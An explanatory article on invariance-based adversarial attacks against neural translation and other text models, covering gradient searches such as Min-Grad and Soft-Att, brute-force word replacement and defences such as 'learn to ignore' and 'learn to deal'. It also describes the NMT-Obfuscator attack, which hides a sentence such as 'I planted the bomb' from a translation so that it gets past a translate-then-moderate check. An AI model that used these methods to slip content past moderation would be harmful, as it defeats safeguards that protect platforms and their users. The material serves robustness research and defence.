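# Learning to ignore or learning to deal with nonsensical input: two defences for text models

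## Two opposite ways a text model can fail when its input changes

Text models such as translation systems can fail in two opposite ways when someone alters their input. A harmless change may disrupt the output, or a change that destroys the meaning may leave the output unchanged. An invariance-based attack tries to cause the second failure by replacing many words of a text, often until the text is nonsense. It succeeds if the model still gives its original output. Researchers have proposed two contrasting defences for translation models. One trains the model to give the altered text a different output, and the other trains it to output the same fixed sentence for all nonsensical input.

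Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a neural network that predicts the output one token at a time. The text to translate is the source sentence. A preprocessing step cuts less common words into pieces called subword tokens, so that a vocabulary of fixed size can cover almost any text; one such system split "undiscovered" into "und", "is" and "covered". At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the source sentence and the tokens it has produced so far, and a search procedure keeps the few likeliest partial translations and extends them until one is complete. Training uses pairs of a source sentence and a gold translation, which is the human reference translation that serves as the target. It adjusts the network to lower the loss

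L = −Σ log q(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, x),

where x is the source sentence, tᵢ is the i-th token of the gold translation and q is the probability that the network gives it. Every term in the sum needs a gold token.

A text model is over-sensitive when a harmless change to its input alters its output. Misspellings, synonyms and words that sound alike can all spoil a translation this way. The studies that showed this had a clear standard, since a noisy sentence should get the same translation as the clean one. In *Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs*, Chaturvedi, KP and Garain (2019) tested for the opposite failure, in which a system keeps its translation even after an attacker has replaced several words.

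The translation often stayed the same even when the input was changed into nonsense. The English-French model was a Transformer, the network design that also underlies today's large language models. It translated "There are many, many problems out there" as "Il y a de nombreux problèmes". An automated search combining two techniques, Min-Grad and Soft-Att, then changed the English to "look numerous supported stays behold problems hundred there", and the model gave exactly the same French. The English-German model likewise gave "Geht es um das Licht?" for both "Is it something about the light?" and "Is Bald passage about the light?".

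Excessive invariance is the failure in which the meaning of the input changes but the output doesn't. Different inputs can sometimes rightly produce the same output. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that "He is playing guitar" and "She plays guitar" would rightly share a translation in a language without gender markers or a continuous tense. They object to the nonsense cases because users will lose trust in a system that gives two completely different sentences the same translation, even if one is gibberish.

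### Where the idea comes from

The term comes from research on image classifiers. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that could also run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They divided those values into the class scores, which determine the answer, and the remaining values, which the classifier does not use. They then combined the class scores from one photograph with the unused values from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 classes as the first. A variant of the attack also worked on a conventional network, although the scores matched only approximately.

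Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the standard training objective. It rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to name the class, but not for taking account of the remaining evidence. Translation models are trained with a loss from the same family, though that alone does not show that their failures have the same cause.

Their definitions compare the model with an oracle, an idealised judge who always knows the right label. A model is over-sensitive if altering the input from x to x* changes its decision D but not the oracle's judgement o, so that D(x*) ≠ D(x) while o(x*) = o(x). It is excessively invariant if the alteration changes the oracle's judgement but not the model's decision, so that D(x*) = D(x) while o(x*) ≠ o(x). A year earlier, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) had drawn a similar contrast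 between oversensitive image models and reading-comprehension models that miss how a small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. The names still vary. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls the two kinds of attacked input "fickle" and "obstinate".

### Why curing one failure can worsen the other

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is completely safe from attacks on over-sensitivity, because no change to the input can alter its output. For the same reason, it is completely vulnerable to invariance-based attacks, which exploit a model's failure to change its output when it should. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use this example to argue that accuracy and stability are not enough. Models also need to be tested for whether their output changes when the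 correct answer does.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* how useful models run into the same problem. The usual defence trains a model to give the same answer for every input within some distance ε of the original, measured by a simple formula such as the largest change to any single pixel. Such formulas are a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. In one of their examples, replacing the bird in a photograph with a pineapple is the same size of change as adding invisible noise.

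Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true label. Because the distance is a poor guide to meaning, some harmless changes are larger than ε*. If the defender sets ε at or below ε*, those harmless changes can still change the model's answer. If the defender sets ε above ε*, the model learns to keep its answer even after a change that makes it wrong. No value of ε avoids both failures. A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always ranks harmless changes below meaningful ones is as hard as solving the classification task.

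Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 40 people judging which digit each image showed. One attack changed a small number of pixels, typically about 25, to turn one digit into another. Where people agreed that the digit had changed, an undefended model matched their new label 80% of the time, while a model hardened against changes to a few pixels matched it 38% of the time. Another model's designers had proved that it would keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change up to a certain size. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the model agreed with human labellers on 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of that size leave the digit the same.

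Digits are an easy and rather odd domain, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because no other image task had models with strong robustness to test. For text, the best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained BERT, a widely used language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Defensive training that randomly swapped in synonyms cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of antonym attacks, which replaced one word with its antonym and so probably changed the right answer, rose from 56% to 63%. With RoBERTa, a related model, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%.

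That drawback is real but modest, and it did not appear everywhere. When the attacker inserted or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, the trade-off appeared on a task of spotting duplicate questions but not on the sentence-inference task. A more conventional form of adversarial training cut synonym attacks on BERT to about 22% and left antonym attacks roughly unchanged. Chen and colleagues also tried training on both kinds of example at once, pulling the model's internal representation of a sentence towards its synonym version and pushing it away from its antonym version. Compared with the undefended BERT model, this cut antonym attacks from 57% to 34% and synonym attacks from 36% to 26%, though it protected less well against synonym attacks than the one-sided training had. So it seems that one-sided training tends to produce the trade-off and that a defender can partly avoid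 it.

Defending against excessive invariance can also make a model more vulnerable to small perturbations. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, again used digits and measured accuracy on 100 attacked images of each kind. Training against small perturbations raised their network's accuracy on perturbed images from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its accuracy on invariance examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. When they then trained that network on invariance examples, its accuracy on those rose to 67.0%, but its accuracy on perturbed images fell to 52.1%. Training on both kinds together did better, with 79.0% on perturbed images and 71.0% on invariance examples. A defence against excessive invariance in translation could similarly make a model more vulnerable to small perturbations, and an evaluation that reports only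 the attack's success rate will miss this.

### Nonsense has no gold translation

Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks on classifiers. The defender generates attacked inputs, pairs each one with its correct output and adds the pairs to the training data. For over-sensitivity, the defender can reuse the original labels, because a harmless change leaves them valid.

Invariance examples take more work because the old label is now wrong. Rauter and colleagues asked ten people to label 500 altered digits and used the most common answer for each. When they instead kept each digit's original label, the accuracy of their standard network on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. People could still give the altered digits a meaningful label, such as "eight" for a three that had become an eight.

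A human translator has no correct translation to give for "look numerous supported stays behold problems hundred there". Chaturvedi and colleagues ended their 2019 paper with this difficulty, and the doctoral thesis *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Systems* (Chaturvedi, 2021) calls standard adversarial training infeasible for this reason. The training loss is a sum over gold tokens, and here there are none. Reusing the translation of the original sentence would train the model to do what the attacker wants.

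The image research does not settle what to do here either, because it mostly leaves out inputs that nobody could label. Tramèr and colleagues let their oracle put such inputs into a "garbage class" and exclude them from their definition of an invariance example. Their theory and experiments therefore concern inputs that have acquired a new meaning. Many of the sentences from translation attacks have lost their meaning without gaining another, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same trade-off applies to them.

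*Ignorance is Bliss* (Chaturvedi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2022) proposed two ways to train without a gold translation. "Learn to deal" trains the model to translate a clean text and its noisy version differently, which requires no correct output for the noisy text. "Learn to ignore" trains the model to answer every noisy text with one fixed dummy sentence in the target language, such as the German for "This sentence is not correct". The dummy sentence serves as the missing target, so ordinary training on pairs is possible. Both defences made the attack succeed less often, but "learn to ignore" had a much larger effect.

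The "learn to ignore" defence is itself a form of invariance, because on nonsense the defended model behaves like a classifier that gives the same answer to everything. If this is acceptable, it is because the answer is correct for the inputs that receive it and the model can distinguish those inputs from genuine ones.

### Four things that "ignore" and "deal" could mean

Both names can mislead. In the 2022 paper, ignoring a text means rejecting all of it. The supplementary material for *Ignorance is Bliss* shows the English sentence "Now one other thing happened around this same time" altered to "anymore exception another stuff arrived in the similar meanwhile". The defended model replied "Cette phrase n'est pas correcte", which contains nothing from the source, not even the parts that a reader could still understand.

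Elsewhere in the literature, including *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), ignoring means skipping only the corrupted words and using the rest. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use a rationale model, which selects the part of a text that is relevant to the task and answers from that part alone. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested such models against attacks that insert extra text. Under the strongest attack, many of them lost less than 10% of their performance, compared with 11% to 27% for models that read everything, although the results varied considerably with the wording and position of the inserted text. Skipping suits these attacks because they leave the original text intact. An invariance-based attack on a translation model overwrites words, so a model that skipped the corrupted words would have only part of the original sentence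 to translate.

"Learn to deal" requires only that the output change when the input does, which is much weaker than requiring the new output to be correct. In the supplement, the defended model translated "We have eco-friendly shrimp" into German as "Wir haben ökofreundliche Garnelen". After the attacker inserted "Hadron" and "ecological", it produced "Wir haben ökologische Hadam-Garnelen", with a garbled word where "Hadron" should have been. In a French example about someone moving up through a building, the attacker scrambled most of the sentence, but the only change in the translation was that it left out the third floor. Both pairs count as successes for the defence. The shrimp translation at least reflects the edit, but a user could learn almost nothing about what happened to the input from the missing floor.

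In everyday speech, dealing with a garbled message, such as a badly typed text, means working out what the writer meant. Research on misspellings and other noise has long pursued this goal, with the original translation as the desired result. This is sometimes possible for attacked sentences too. The altered version of "There are many, many problems out there" contains "Numerous", "problems" and "there", so a patient reader might well guess the original. A translation model that guessed it would write "Il y a de nombreux problèmes". But the attack success rate is the share of attacked sentences whose altered version receives exactly the original output, so that guess would count as a success for the attacker. The metric cannot distinguish a model that recovered the meaning despite the noise from one that never detected the noise.

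## How invariance attacks on translation models work

An attacker who wants to keep a translation unchanged needs to know how close each altered sentence comes to producing it. In 2019 Chaturvedi and colleagues measured this with the usual training loss L, but replaced the gold translation with the model's own translation of the original sentence, right or wrong. The tokens tᵢ in the formula for L come from that translation, and x is the altered sentence being tested. A low L means that the model still gives the original translation a high probability. The attack adjusts the sentence and keeps the network fixed, the reverse of training. Because the attacker doesn't need a human translation, the lack of one hampers only the defender.

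The attacker needs a copy of the model because the search uses gradients, which measure how quickly the loss changes as each part of the input changes. Replacements come from a list of whole English words that appear in both the training text and the model's vocabulary, with 9,723 words for the English-German models and 11,699 for the English-French ones. The model reads subword tokens, so a replacement can land in the middle of a word, which is partly why the altered sentences look so odd. For example, replacing the "is" in "und-is-covered" with "submitted" produced "undsubmitted covered".

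### Choosing a position and then a word

The network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Min-Grad, the first half of the attack, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding eᵢ at each position i. It then picks the position r where that gradient is shortest:

r = argmin ‖∇L with respect to eᵢ‖₂, over the positions not yet visited in this pass.

A small gradient at a token suggests that the translation depends little on that token, which makes it a promising one to replace. This may not hold for a replacement, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the embedding, and a new word changes it a lot. Min-Grad also determines only the order of the replacements, since the attacker visits every position in each pass.

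The attacker now needs a word for that position. Testing every candidate would take about 10,000 runs of the model, and Soft-Att avoids this by starting with a blend of them all. If pⱼ is the weight on candidate word j and wⱼ is its embedding, the model receives

e = Σ pⱼwⱼ

at the chosen position. The weights start out equal. Gradient descent then shifts them, step by step, in whatever direction lowers L. A blend isn't a word, and a low loss for the blend guarantees nothing about any single word in it. The attacker therefore continues until one word has held more than 0.9 of the weight for 10 steps in a row, or until 1,000 steps have passed, and takes the word with the most weight.

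The attack uses the loss to decide whether to keep each replacement word. It always keeps the first one, however much the loss rises. After that, it accepts a replacement only if the loss falls below its value at the last accepted replacement. Once the loss is down to its level for the original sentence, the attack accepts any replacement that keeps it below that level. Without this looser rule, every replacement would have to lower the loss further, and the attack would replace fewer words.

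The attacker makes up to five passes over the sentence and stops early if a pass changes nothing. In later passes, the attacker can replace a word again if another one lowers the loss further. Later choices can therefore correct for damage from earlier ones, and the final words fit each other and this particular model, even though they make no sense together to a reader. This takes a lot of computation, up to 20 × 1,000 × 5 = 100,000 gradient steps for a sentence of 20 tokens.

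HotFlip, the method that Chaturvedi and colleagues used for comparison, is far cheaper. Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues had designed it to make text classifiers fail by changing a few characters, but it also works on whole words, and an attacker can use it to preserve an output as well as to change one. It estimates the effect of every possible swap from a single gradient calculation. Suppose that position i holds word a and the attacker is considering word b. K P, in *Adversarial Attack on Neural Machine Translation System*, a 2019 master's dissertation by one of Chaturvedi's co-authors, gives the estimated change in the loss as

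ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x(i,b) − ∂L/∂x(i,a),

where x(i,b) is an input that equals 1 if word b is at position i and 0 otherwise. An attacker who wants to keep the translation takes the swap with the lowest estimate. This is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the loss as a straight line between the two words. That is reasonable for a small step, but unrelated words can lie far apart and the loss may curve sharply on the way. Soft-Att recalculates the gradient at every step and so can follow the curve.

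K P compared the two methods on simpler translation models trained on image captions. The attacker could change only one word per sentence, and K P ruled out replacements whose embeddings were close to the original word's. Using HotFlip to pick both the position and the word preserved the translation of about 5% to 6% of sentences. Using Min-Grad to pick the position and HotFlip to pick the word raised this to between 16% and 21%. Min-Grad with Soft-Att reached 57% to 62%.

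In one of K P's examples, the English-German model translated both "a girl plays in a small pool" and "a girl plays in a cupcake pool" as "ein mädchen spielt in einem kleinen pool", although nothing in the second sentence corresponds to "kleinen" ("small"). The model may have replaced "cupcake" with a word that often comes before "pool" in captions, though K P did not test this.

### Results on TED talks

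Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the full attack, which makes many replacements per sentence, on 500 randomly chosen test sentences. They attacked four models they had trained on transcripts of TED talks, a Transformer and a BLSTM for each of English-German and English-French. A BLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence token by token in both directions.

These were small models by current standards, trained on 167,888 German and 192,304 French sentence pairs. On the test set, the Transformers scored 29.27 for German and 43.15 for French on BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in two texts overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the translations that the attack preserved were already wrong. For example, "undiscovered or unidentified" was translated into German as "unbehandelt oder geklärt", roughly "untreated or cleared up".

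The table gives the results for the Transformers. "Replaced" is the average share of positions in a sentence where the attacker put a new word.

| Attack | German: success | German: replaced | French: success | French: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, random order | 35.0% | 26% | 40.6% | 24% |
| HotFlip with Min-Grad | 45.0% | 26% | 44.0% | 23% |
| Soft-Att, random order | 50.2% | 40% | 59.0% | 37% |
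| Soft-Att with Min-Grad | 61.6% | 41% | 64.8% | 36% |

Soft-Att both replaced more words and preserved more translations. The averages include failed attacks, but figures from K P for the same experiment suggest that the attack did not succeed mainly where it had changed little. Among the successful attacks alone, Min-Grad with Soft-Att replaced an average of 43% of positions for German and 37% for French, and 92% in the most extreme cases.

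The BLSTMs were easier targets for the full attack, which succeeded on 67.8% of German and 70.8% of French sentences while replacing about 60% of positions. But HotFlip had lower success rates on the BLSTMs than on the Transformers, so a comparison based on HotFlip alone would have made the BLSTMs look more robust. Chaturvedi and colleagues looked for a pattern in the words the attack replaced and found none. The attack replaced both common function words and words central to the topic, and some of the replacements were names.

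### Why the success rate can mislead

An attacker can raise the success rate by replacing fewer words, because the rate counts a sentence with one new word the same as a sentence with ten, and the translation is more likely to stay the same when only one word changes. Counting replacements helps, but even many replacements can preserve the meaning if they are synonyms. An identical translation may also be correct because the target language lacks a distinction that the source language makes.

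Chaturvedi and colleagues dealt with this by running each pair of original and altered sentences through the three models that were not under attack. Take an attack on the German Transformer. If the altered sentence still means the same thing, the French models should keep their translations too. If German simply doesn't mark the difference, the German BLSTM should keep its translation. When the other models' translations change a great deal and only the attacked model's stays put, the fault is probably in the attacked model. For an attack method M and n models, they combined these checks into one score:

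e(M) = [b(src) + (100 − b₁) + b₂ + … + bₙ] / (n + 1).

Here b(src) is the BLEU score between the original and altered source sentences, b₁ is the BLEU score between the attacked model's two translations, and b₂ to bₙ are the same for the other models. A lower e(M) means a more effective attack. When Min-Grad with Soft-Att attacked the German Transformer, the source sentences scored 31.17 and the attacked model's translations 88.55, which contributes 100 − 88.55 = 11.45. The French Transformer's translations scored 31.09, the German BLSTM's 20.63 and the French BLSTM's 27.43. So

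e(M) = (31.17 + 11.45 + 31.09 + 20.63 + 27.43) / 5 = 24.35.

HotFlip in random order scored 39.63 on the same model. It left the source sentences much closer to the originals, at 51.04, yet preserved the translations less well, at 80.49, so Soft-Att's advantage doesn't come from making fewer changes.

Min-Grad looks less useful for improving e(M). Combined with HotFlip, it raised the success rate but made e(M) slightly worse on all four models. Combined with Soft-Att, it improved e(M) by less than a point on three models and made it worse on the French Transformer, from 23.38 to 24.26. Choosing the order carefully seems to help the attacker keep the exact translation, but there is little sign that it alters sentences more thoroughly.

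The composite score can also favour an attack that fails. Suppose an attacker replaced every word at random and all four models then gave completely different translations. Every BLEU score would be zero, and e(M) would be (0 + 100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20. The attack would have failed on every sentence but would still beat the 24.35 above. The attacked model's behaviour makes up only a fifth of the score, and even less when more models are compared. Changes in the other models' translations also may not show that the meaning changed, since an over-sensitive model changes its translation even when the meaning is the same. So e(M) is useful alongside the success rate but can't replace it.

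The low BLEU scores from the other models do suggest that these altered sentences are mostly specific to the model under attack, so an attacker can't count on preparing them with one model and using them on another. Without access to the target model's gradients, the attacker needs a search that uses only that model's outputs.

### Brute force and the value of many tries

The simplest brute-force attack needs no gradients. The attacker picks a position in the input, tries replacement words there one at a time, and runs the model on each version. When a word leaves the translation unchanged, the attacker keeps it and moves on to the next position.

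The supplementary material for *Ignorance is Bliss* gives six results of a brute-force attack but not the exact procedure. In one, "Everything seems to have gone fine" became "Anything appears gift Those intentionally okay happening", and the model translated both as "Tout semble bien se passer". Some of the new words are close in meaning to the old ones. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that the attack on their 2022 models, before any defence, succeeded on 84.0% of German and 84.6% of French sentences, well above the rates from 2019.

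K P describes a limited version of exhaustive search that shows how much such a search can gain. It changed one word, at the last, second-last or third-last position of the sentence, and considered the whole vocabulary. It chose the word that kept the output of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the source sentence, closest to the original output. This version used the model's internal values but not its gradients. It preserved the translation of 35% to 44% of sentences, depending on the language and position, compared with 27% to 37% for Soft-Att and 7% to 17% for HotFlip with the same measure and positions. Soft-Att's shortcut therefore misses some replacements that a full search finds, and HotFlip's misses most of them.

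Simple probability shows why many tries matter so much. If each candidate preserves the output with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n candidates does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 500 candidates and p = 1%, the chance that at least one works is 99%. With p = 0.1%, it is 39%. If the attacker tried all 9,723 words on the English-German list and each had a 0.01% chance of working, at least one would work 62% of the time. A defence that makes each candidate ten times less likely to work can therefore reduce the attacker's overall success by much less than a factor of ten. A test that tries only a few candidates per sentence could make such a defence look much stronger than it is.

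Real candidates are not independent, because they share most of their words and go through the same network. Many candidates will work on some sentences and none on others. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that every candidate works on the same 1% of sentences and none works on the rest, so 500 tries would succeed no more often than one. Real attacks fall between this case and independence, and the formula overstates how often repeated blind tries succeed when sentences differ in how easy they are to attack.

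But an attacker who builds on partial success can do far better than one who keeps guessing at random. Suppose that 1% of words would leave the translation unchanged at each of seven positions. If the positions were independent, guessing all seven words at once would succeed about once in 100 trillion tries. Replacing one word at a time, and keeping each replacement that works, would take about 100 tries per position, or 700 in all. The 700 is only an illustration, because the share of usable words probably changes as the sentence fills up with unrelated ones. Still, it explains how a search can replace most of a sentence when replacing as many words at random would almost never preserve the translation.

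### Hiding a whole sentence with one word

K P imagines someone using this attack against a moderation system that translates posts into one language before checking them. If the attacker could add forbidden content to a harmless sentence without changing its translation, that content would get past the check. A scrambled sentence is a poor way to carry a message, though, because human readers can't understand it either.

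A later attack avoids this problem. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) took an ordinary sentence, added a second one that the attacker wants to hide, and searched for one word to put between them so that the model would translate only the first. In one example, the first sentence was a news item about an outage of the NSA's website. The attacker added "Although the password is 1234, do not share it with anyone", where the search had found the word "Although". The French translation covered the outage and left out the password.

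The method uses the same loss as the 2019 attack, with the translation of the first sentence as the target. The attacker starts with a random word, moves its embedding in the direction that lowers the loss, and finds the 20 real tokens closest to the result. The attacker then picks the token that makes the whole text most fluent according to GPT-2, an early language model. The attacker repeats these steps up to 100 times, stopping once the new translation differs from the original by no more than five tokens.

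Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested five hidden sentences on news text. Against Marian, an openly available family of translation models, the attack succeeded on average 76% of the time for French and 50% for German. Against mBART50, a multilingual model, it succeeded 71% of the time for French. Longer sentences were harder to hide. "I planted the bomb" disappeared from Marian's French translations in 94% of cases and from its German ones in 71%. For "the password is 1234, please do not share it with anyone", the rates were 58% and 14%. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also showed one successful attack on DeepL, a commercial translation service, in which the inserted word was "this".

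These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Chaturvedi and colleagues required an identical translation. A margin of five tokens is also generous for the shortest hidden sentence, "it's all fake", because its translation could nearly fit within that margin. But average BLEU scores between the original and new translations were at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the hidden sentences were usually missing from the new translations.

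An earlier attack by Eric Wallace and colleagues could also make a model drop the rest of a text, and it succeeded about as often in the same tests. But the new attack produces more natural-looking input. For Marian's French model, the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely text is according to a language model, was 105 with the new attack and 194 with the earlier one. The added sentence makes sense and has a good translation, so a defence that detects only nonsense would probably miss it.

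## The case for learning to deal with altered meaning

The model failed to translate the sentence about the password, which any competent translator would have put into French. The sentence was fluent English, so a filter for nonsense would probably not have stopped it. In the case for "learn to deal", the nonsense sentences are another sign of the same weakness. If a model gives the same French for "There are many, many problems out there" and for a jumble of mostly unrelated words, it may also be translating ordinary sentences from a few cues and guessing the rest, and it could keep doing so even after learning to reject jumbles.

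K P takes human translators as the standard. A translator notices when someone replaces a word with an unrelated one and changes the translation, but gives the same translation when someone misspells a word. A model that understood its input would do both. A defence that repaired the model's understanding would therefore help with any change of meaning, whether or not the result was nonsense.

### What it means to track the meaning of a text

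Chaturvedi, who led the translation studies, later helped to make this standard precise for models that answer questions about a text. Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, call a model semantically faithful if it meets two conditions. Let T be the text, Q a question and ψ a possible answer. Then:

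- the model answers ψ to Q if and only if T supports ψ as an answer to Q;
- the model gives the same answer to any question Q′ that is equivalent to Q, given T.

If someone edits the text so that it no longer supports ψ, a faithful model must stop answering ψ, and a model that keeps the old answer is excessively invariant. The definition also rules out over-sensitivity, because rewording the text or the question without changing its meaning should not change the answer.

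Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues also argue that if a sentence in the text caused the model's answer, deleting it should change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that sentence, even if the answer was correct. High accuracy on unedited texts is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. The argument has a gap, because a model could use the sentence when it is there and happen to guess the same answer when it isn't. But it is still a problem if the model guesses with full confidence after its evidence has been removed.

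The definition is less clear about what a model should do instead. If the edited text supports a different answer, the model should give it, but if the text supports no answer, the definition only rules out the old one. "Learn to deal" applies this rule to translation by training the model not to give the original translation for the edited text.

### Penalising the old translation

Several losses could discourage a model from translating a clean text and its noisy version the same way. A well-known example is unlikelihood training, though the loss in *Ignorance is Bliss* may differ in its details. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) developed unlikelihood training in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to address a different problem, language models' tendency to repeat themselves. When their Transformer always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences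 in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They attributed much of this to the standard loss, which puts little weight on which token ranks first.

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for chosen unwanted tokens. If the model gives an unwanted token probability p, the penalty is

−log(1 − p).

This is 2.30 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.1, so the penalty is severe only while the model still favours the token. Welleck and colleagues penalised tokens that had already appeared in the text. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) gives the same penalty for a model that writes its output in response to an input text, as a translation model does. For "learn to deal", the unwanted tokens would be those of the original translation, and the whole loss would be

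−Σ log q(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, x) − α Σ log(1 − q(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x′)).

Here x is the clean text with its gold translation t, x′ is the noisy version, y is the translation that the model should no longer give for x′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model translating clean text. The second sum gets smaller as the model assigns less probability to y given x′. The formula doesn't require a gold translation of x′.

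The penalty applies only during training. Afterwards the model translates with the same network and search as before and needs no separate detector, so "learn to deal" doesn't make translation slower. This is also true of "learn to ignore", so it doesn't favour either defence.

Adding such a penalty to a finished model can be quick. In a second version of their method, Welleck and colleagues let the model write a continuation and penalised the repeated sequences in it. They mixed these penalty updates equally with ordinary training updates, and repetition fell substantially in fewer than 1,500 updates.

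### Where the probability goes

When training lowers the probability of the old translation, the probability of something else has to rise. The network first gives each token a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Welleck and colleagues worked out how one training step changes these scores. With a single unwanted token at probability p, the penalty pushes that token's score down by αp. It pushes the score of every other token i up by

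αp · pᵢ / (1 − p),

where pᵢ is that token's current probability. The upward pushes add up to αp, and each token's share depends only on how likely the model already thought it was.

Suppose that on a noisy sentence the model gives "problèmes" probability 0.9, "soucis" (roughly "worries") 0.06, and all other tokens 0.04 between them. With α = 1, the score of "problèmes" gets a downward push of 0.9. "Soucis" gets an upward push of 0.9 × 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.54, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.36. "Soucis" therefore gets the largest upward push, and in this invented example it means nearly the same as "problèmes". Nothing in the loss favours a French word for whatever the attacker put into the English.

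This matters less in the original use of unlikelihood training, where every step also has a correct next token from a human text. The ordinary loss raises the probability of that token while the penalty lowers the probability of the repeated one. A noisy sentence has no correct next token, so only the penalty remains. The model learns that one of an enormous number of possible translations is wrong, and almost nothing about the rest.

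It is also unclear how different the new translation should be. A defender could penalise the probability P of the whole original translation, using −log(1 − P). For a translation of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, P is 0.82 and the penalty is 1.70. If a single token's probability falls to 0.1, P drops to 0.08 and the penalty to 0.09, so changing one word removes about 95% of the penalty. The defended French model that merely left out the third floor made this kind of minimal change.

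Penalising each token separately, as in the formula above, is stricter, but it also penalises words that a good translation of the noisy text would keep. For example, if the altered sentence still begins with "There are", then "Il y a" is probably still the right way to start the translation.

Some noisy sentences keep most of their meaning. One sentence in the supplementary material for *Ignorance is Bliss* was about the West rapidly losing its influence in the world. The attacker turned it into "One ; default western are quickly loses his impact towel searching worldwide", and the undefended model did not change its German translation. A reader might well guess the original too, from "western", "quickly loses", "impact" and "worldwide". Penalising the old translation could train the model not to interpret bad English sensibly. In the extreme, a model that changed its translation after every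 edit, however harmless, would incur almost no penalty but would be badly over-sensitive.

The ordinary loss on clean text may rule out most of these bad solutions. The model still has to translate the clean sentence correctly, and it may have to use more of the words to tell that sentence apart from a noisy version that shares some of them. Only experiments can show whether this kind of training has that effect, and the most useful older evidence comes from question answering.

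### Training a model to be less sure

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested for invariance by repeatedly deleting the word that mattered least to the model's answer, as long as the answer stayed the same. They reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still picked the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", from the accompanying passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

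Another passage named the places where two American football teams had practised before the Super Bowl. The model correctly answered a question about where the Broncos practised. The search first removed the word "Broncos", so a reader could no longer tell which team the question was about. The model still gave the same answer with about the same confidence, so its correct answer to the full question had not depended on the team's name.

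People found the shortened questions about as meaningless as questions shortened at random. On reading comprehension, they scored 80.6 out of 100 with the full questions and 31.7 with the shortened ones. Feng and colleagues also took 150 shortened inputs from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and gave them to a model with a different design, which produced the same answer 81.3% of the time. This strengthens the case for repairing the underlying weakness, because it suggests that different models learn some of the same shortcuts. The replacement attacks on translation seem much more specific to one model.

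Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. Nothing in the models' training had taught them to be unsure about an unanswerable input. So they collected shortened versions of the training examples and continued training to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)).

The first sum rewards the correct answer y on each normal input x. In the second, x̃ is a shortened input and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The number λ sets the balance between the two sums.

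The table shows accuracy on normal inputs and the average number of words left after shortening.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words left before | Words left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 77.41 | 78.03 | 2.27 | 4.97 |
| Inference between sentences | 85.71 | 85.72 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| Questions about images | 61.61 | 61.54 | 2.30 | 2.87 |

The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence fell to 0.52. People's scores on the shortened reading-comprehension questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. So the training made the models depend on more of their input, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement was large for reading comprehension and small elsewhere. In an inference example, the sentence that had shrunk to "dancing" now shrank to "two man dancing", which still gives a reader little information.

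Feng and colleagues also trained on inputs that they had shortened at random to the same lengths, but this improved neither accuracy nor the length of the shortened inputs. Negative examples apparently have to fool the model to be useful. There is reason to expect the same in translation, because the unlikelihood penalty is small when the model isn't fooled. If a random jumble already leaves each token of the old translation with a probability of only 0.01, the penalty is about 0.01 per token and training changes very little. A defender therefore needs a good attack to generate training data, and generating it with a search like Soft-Att would be slow.

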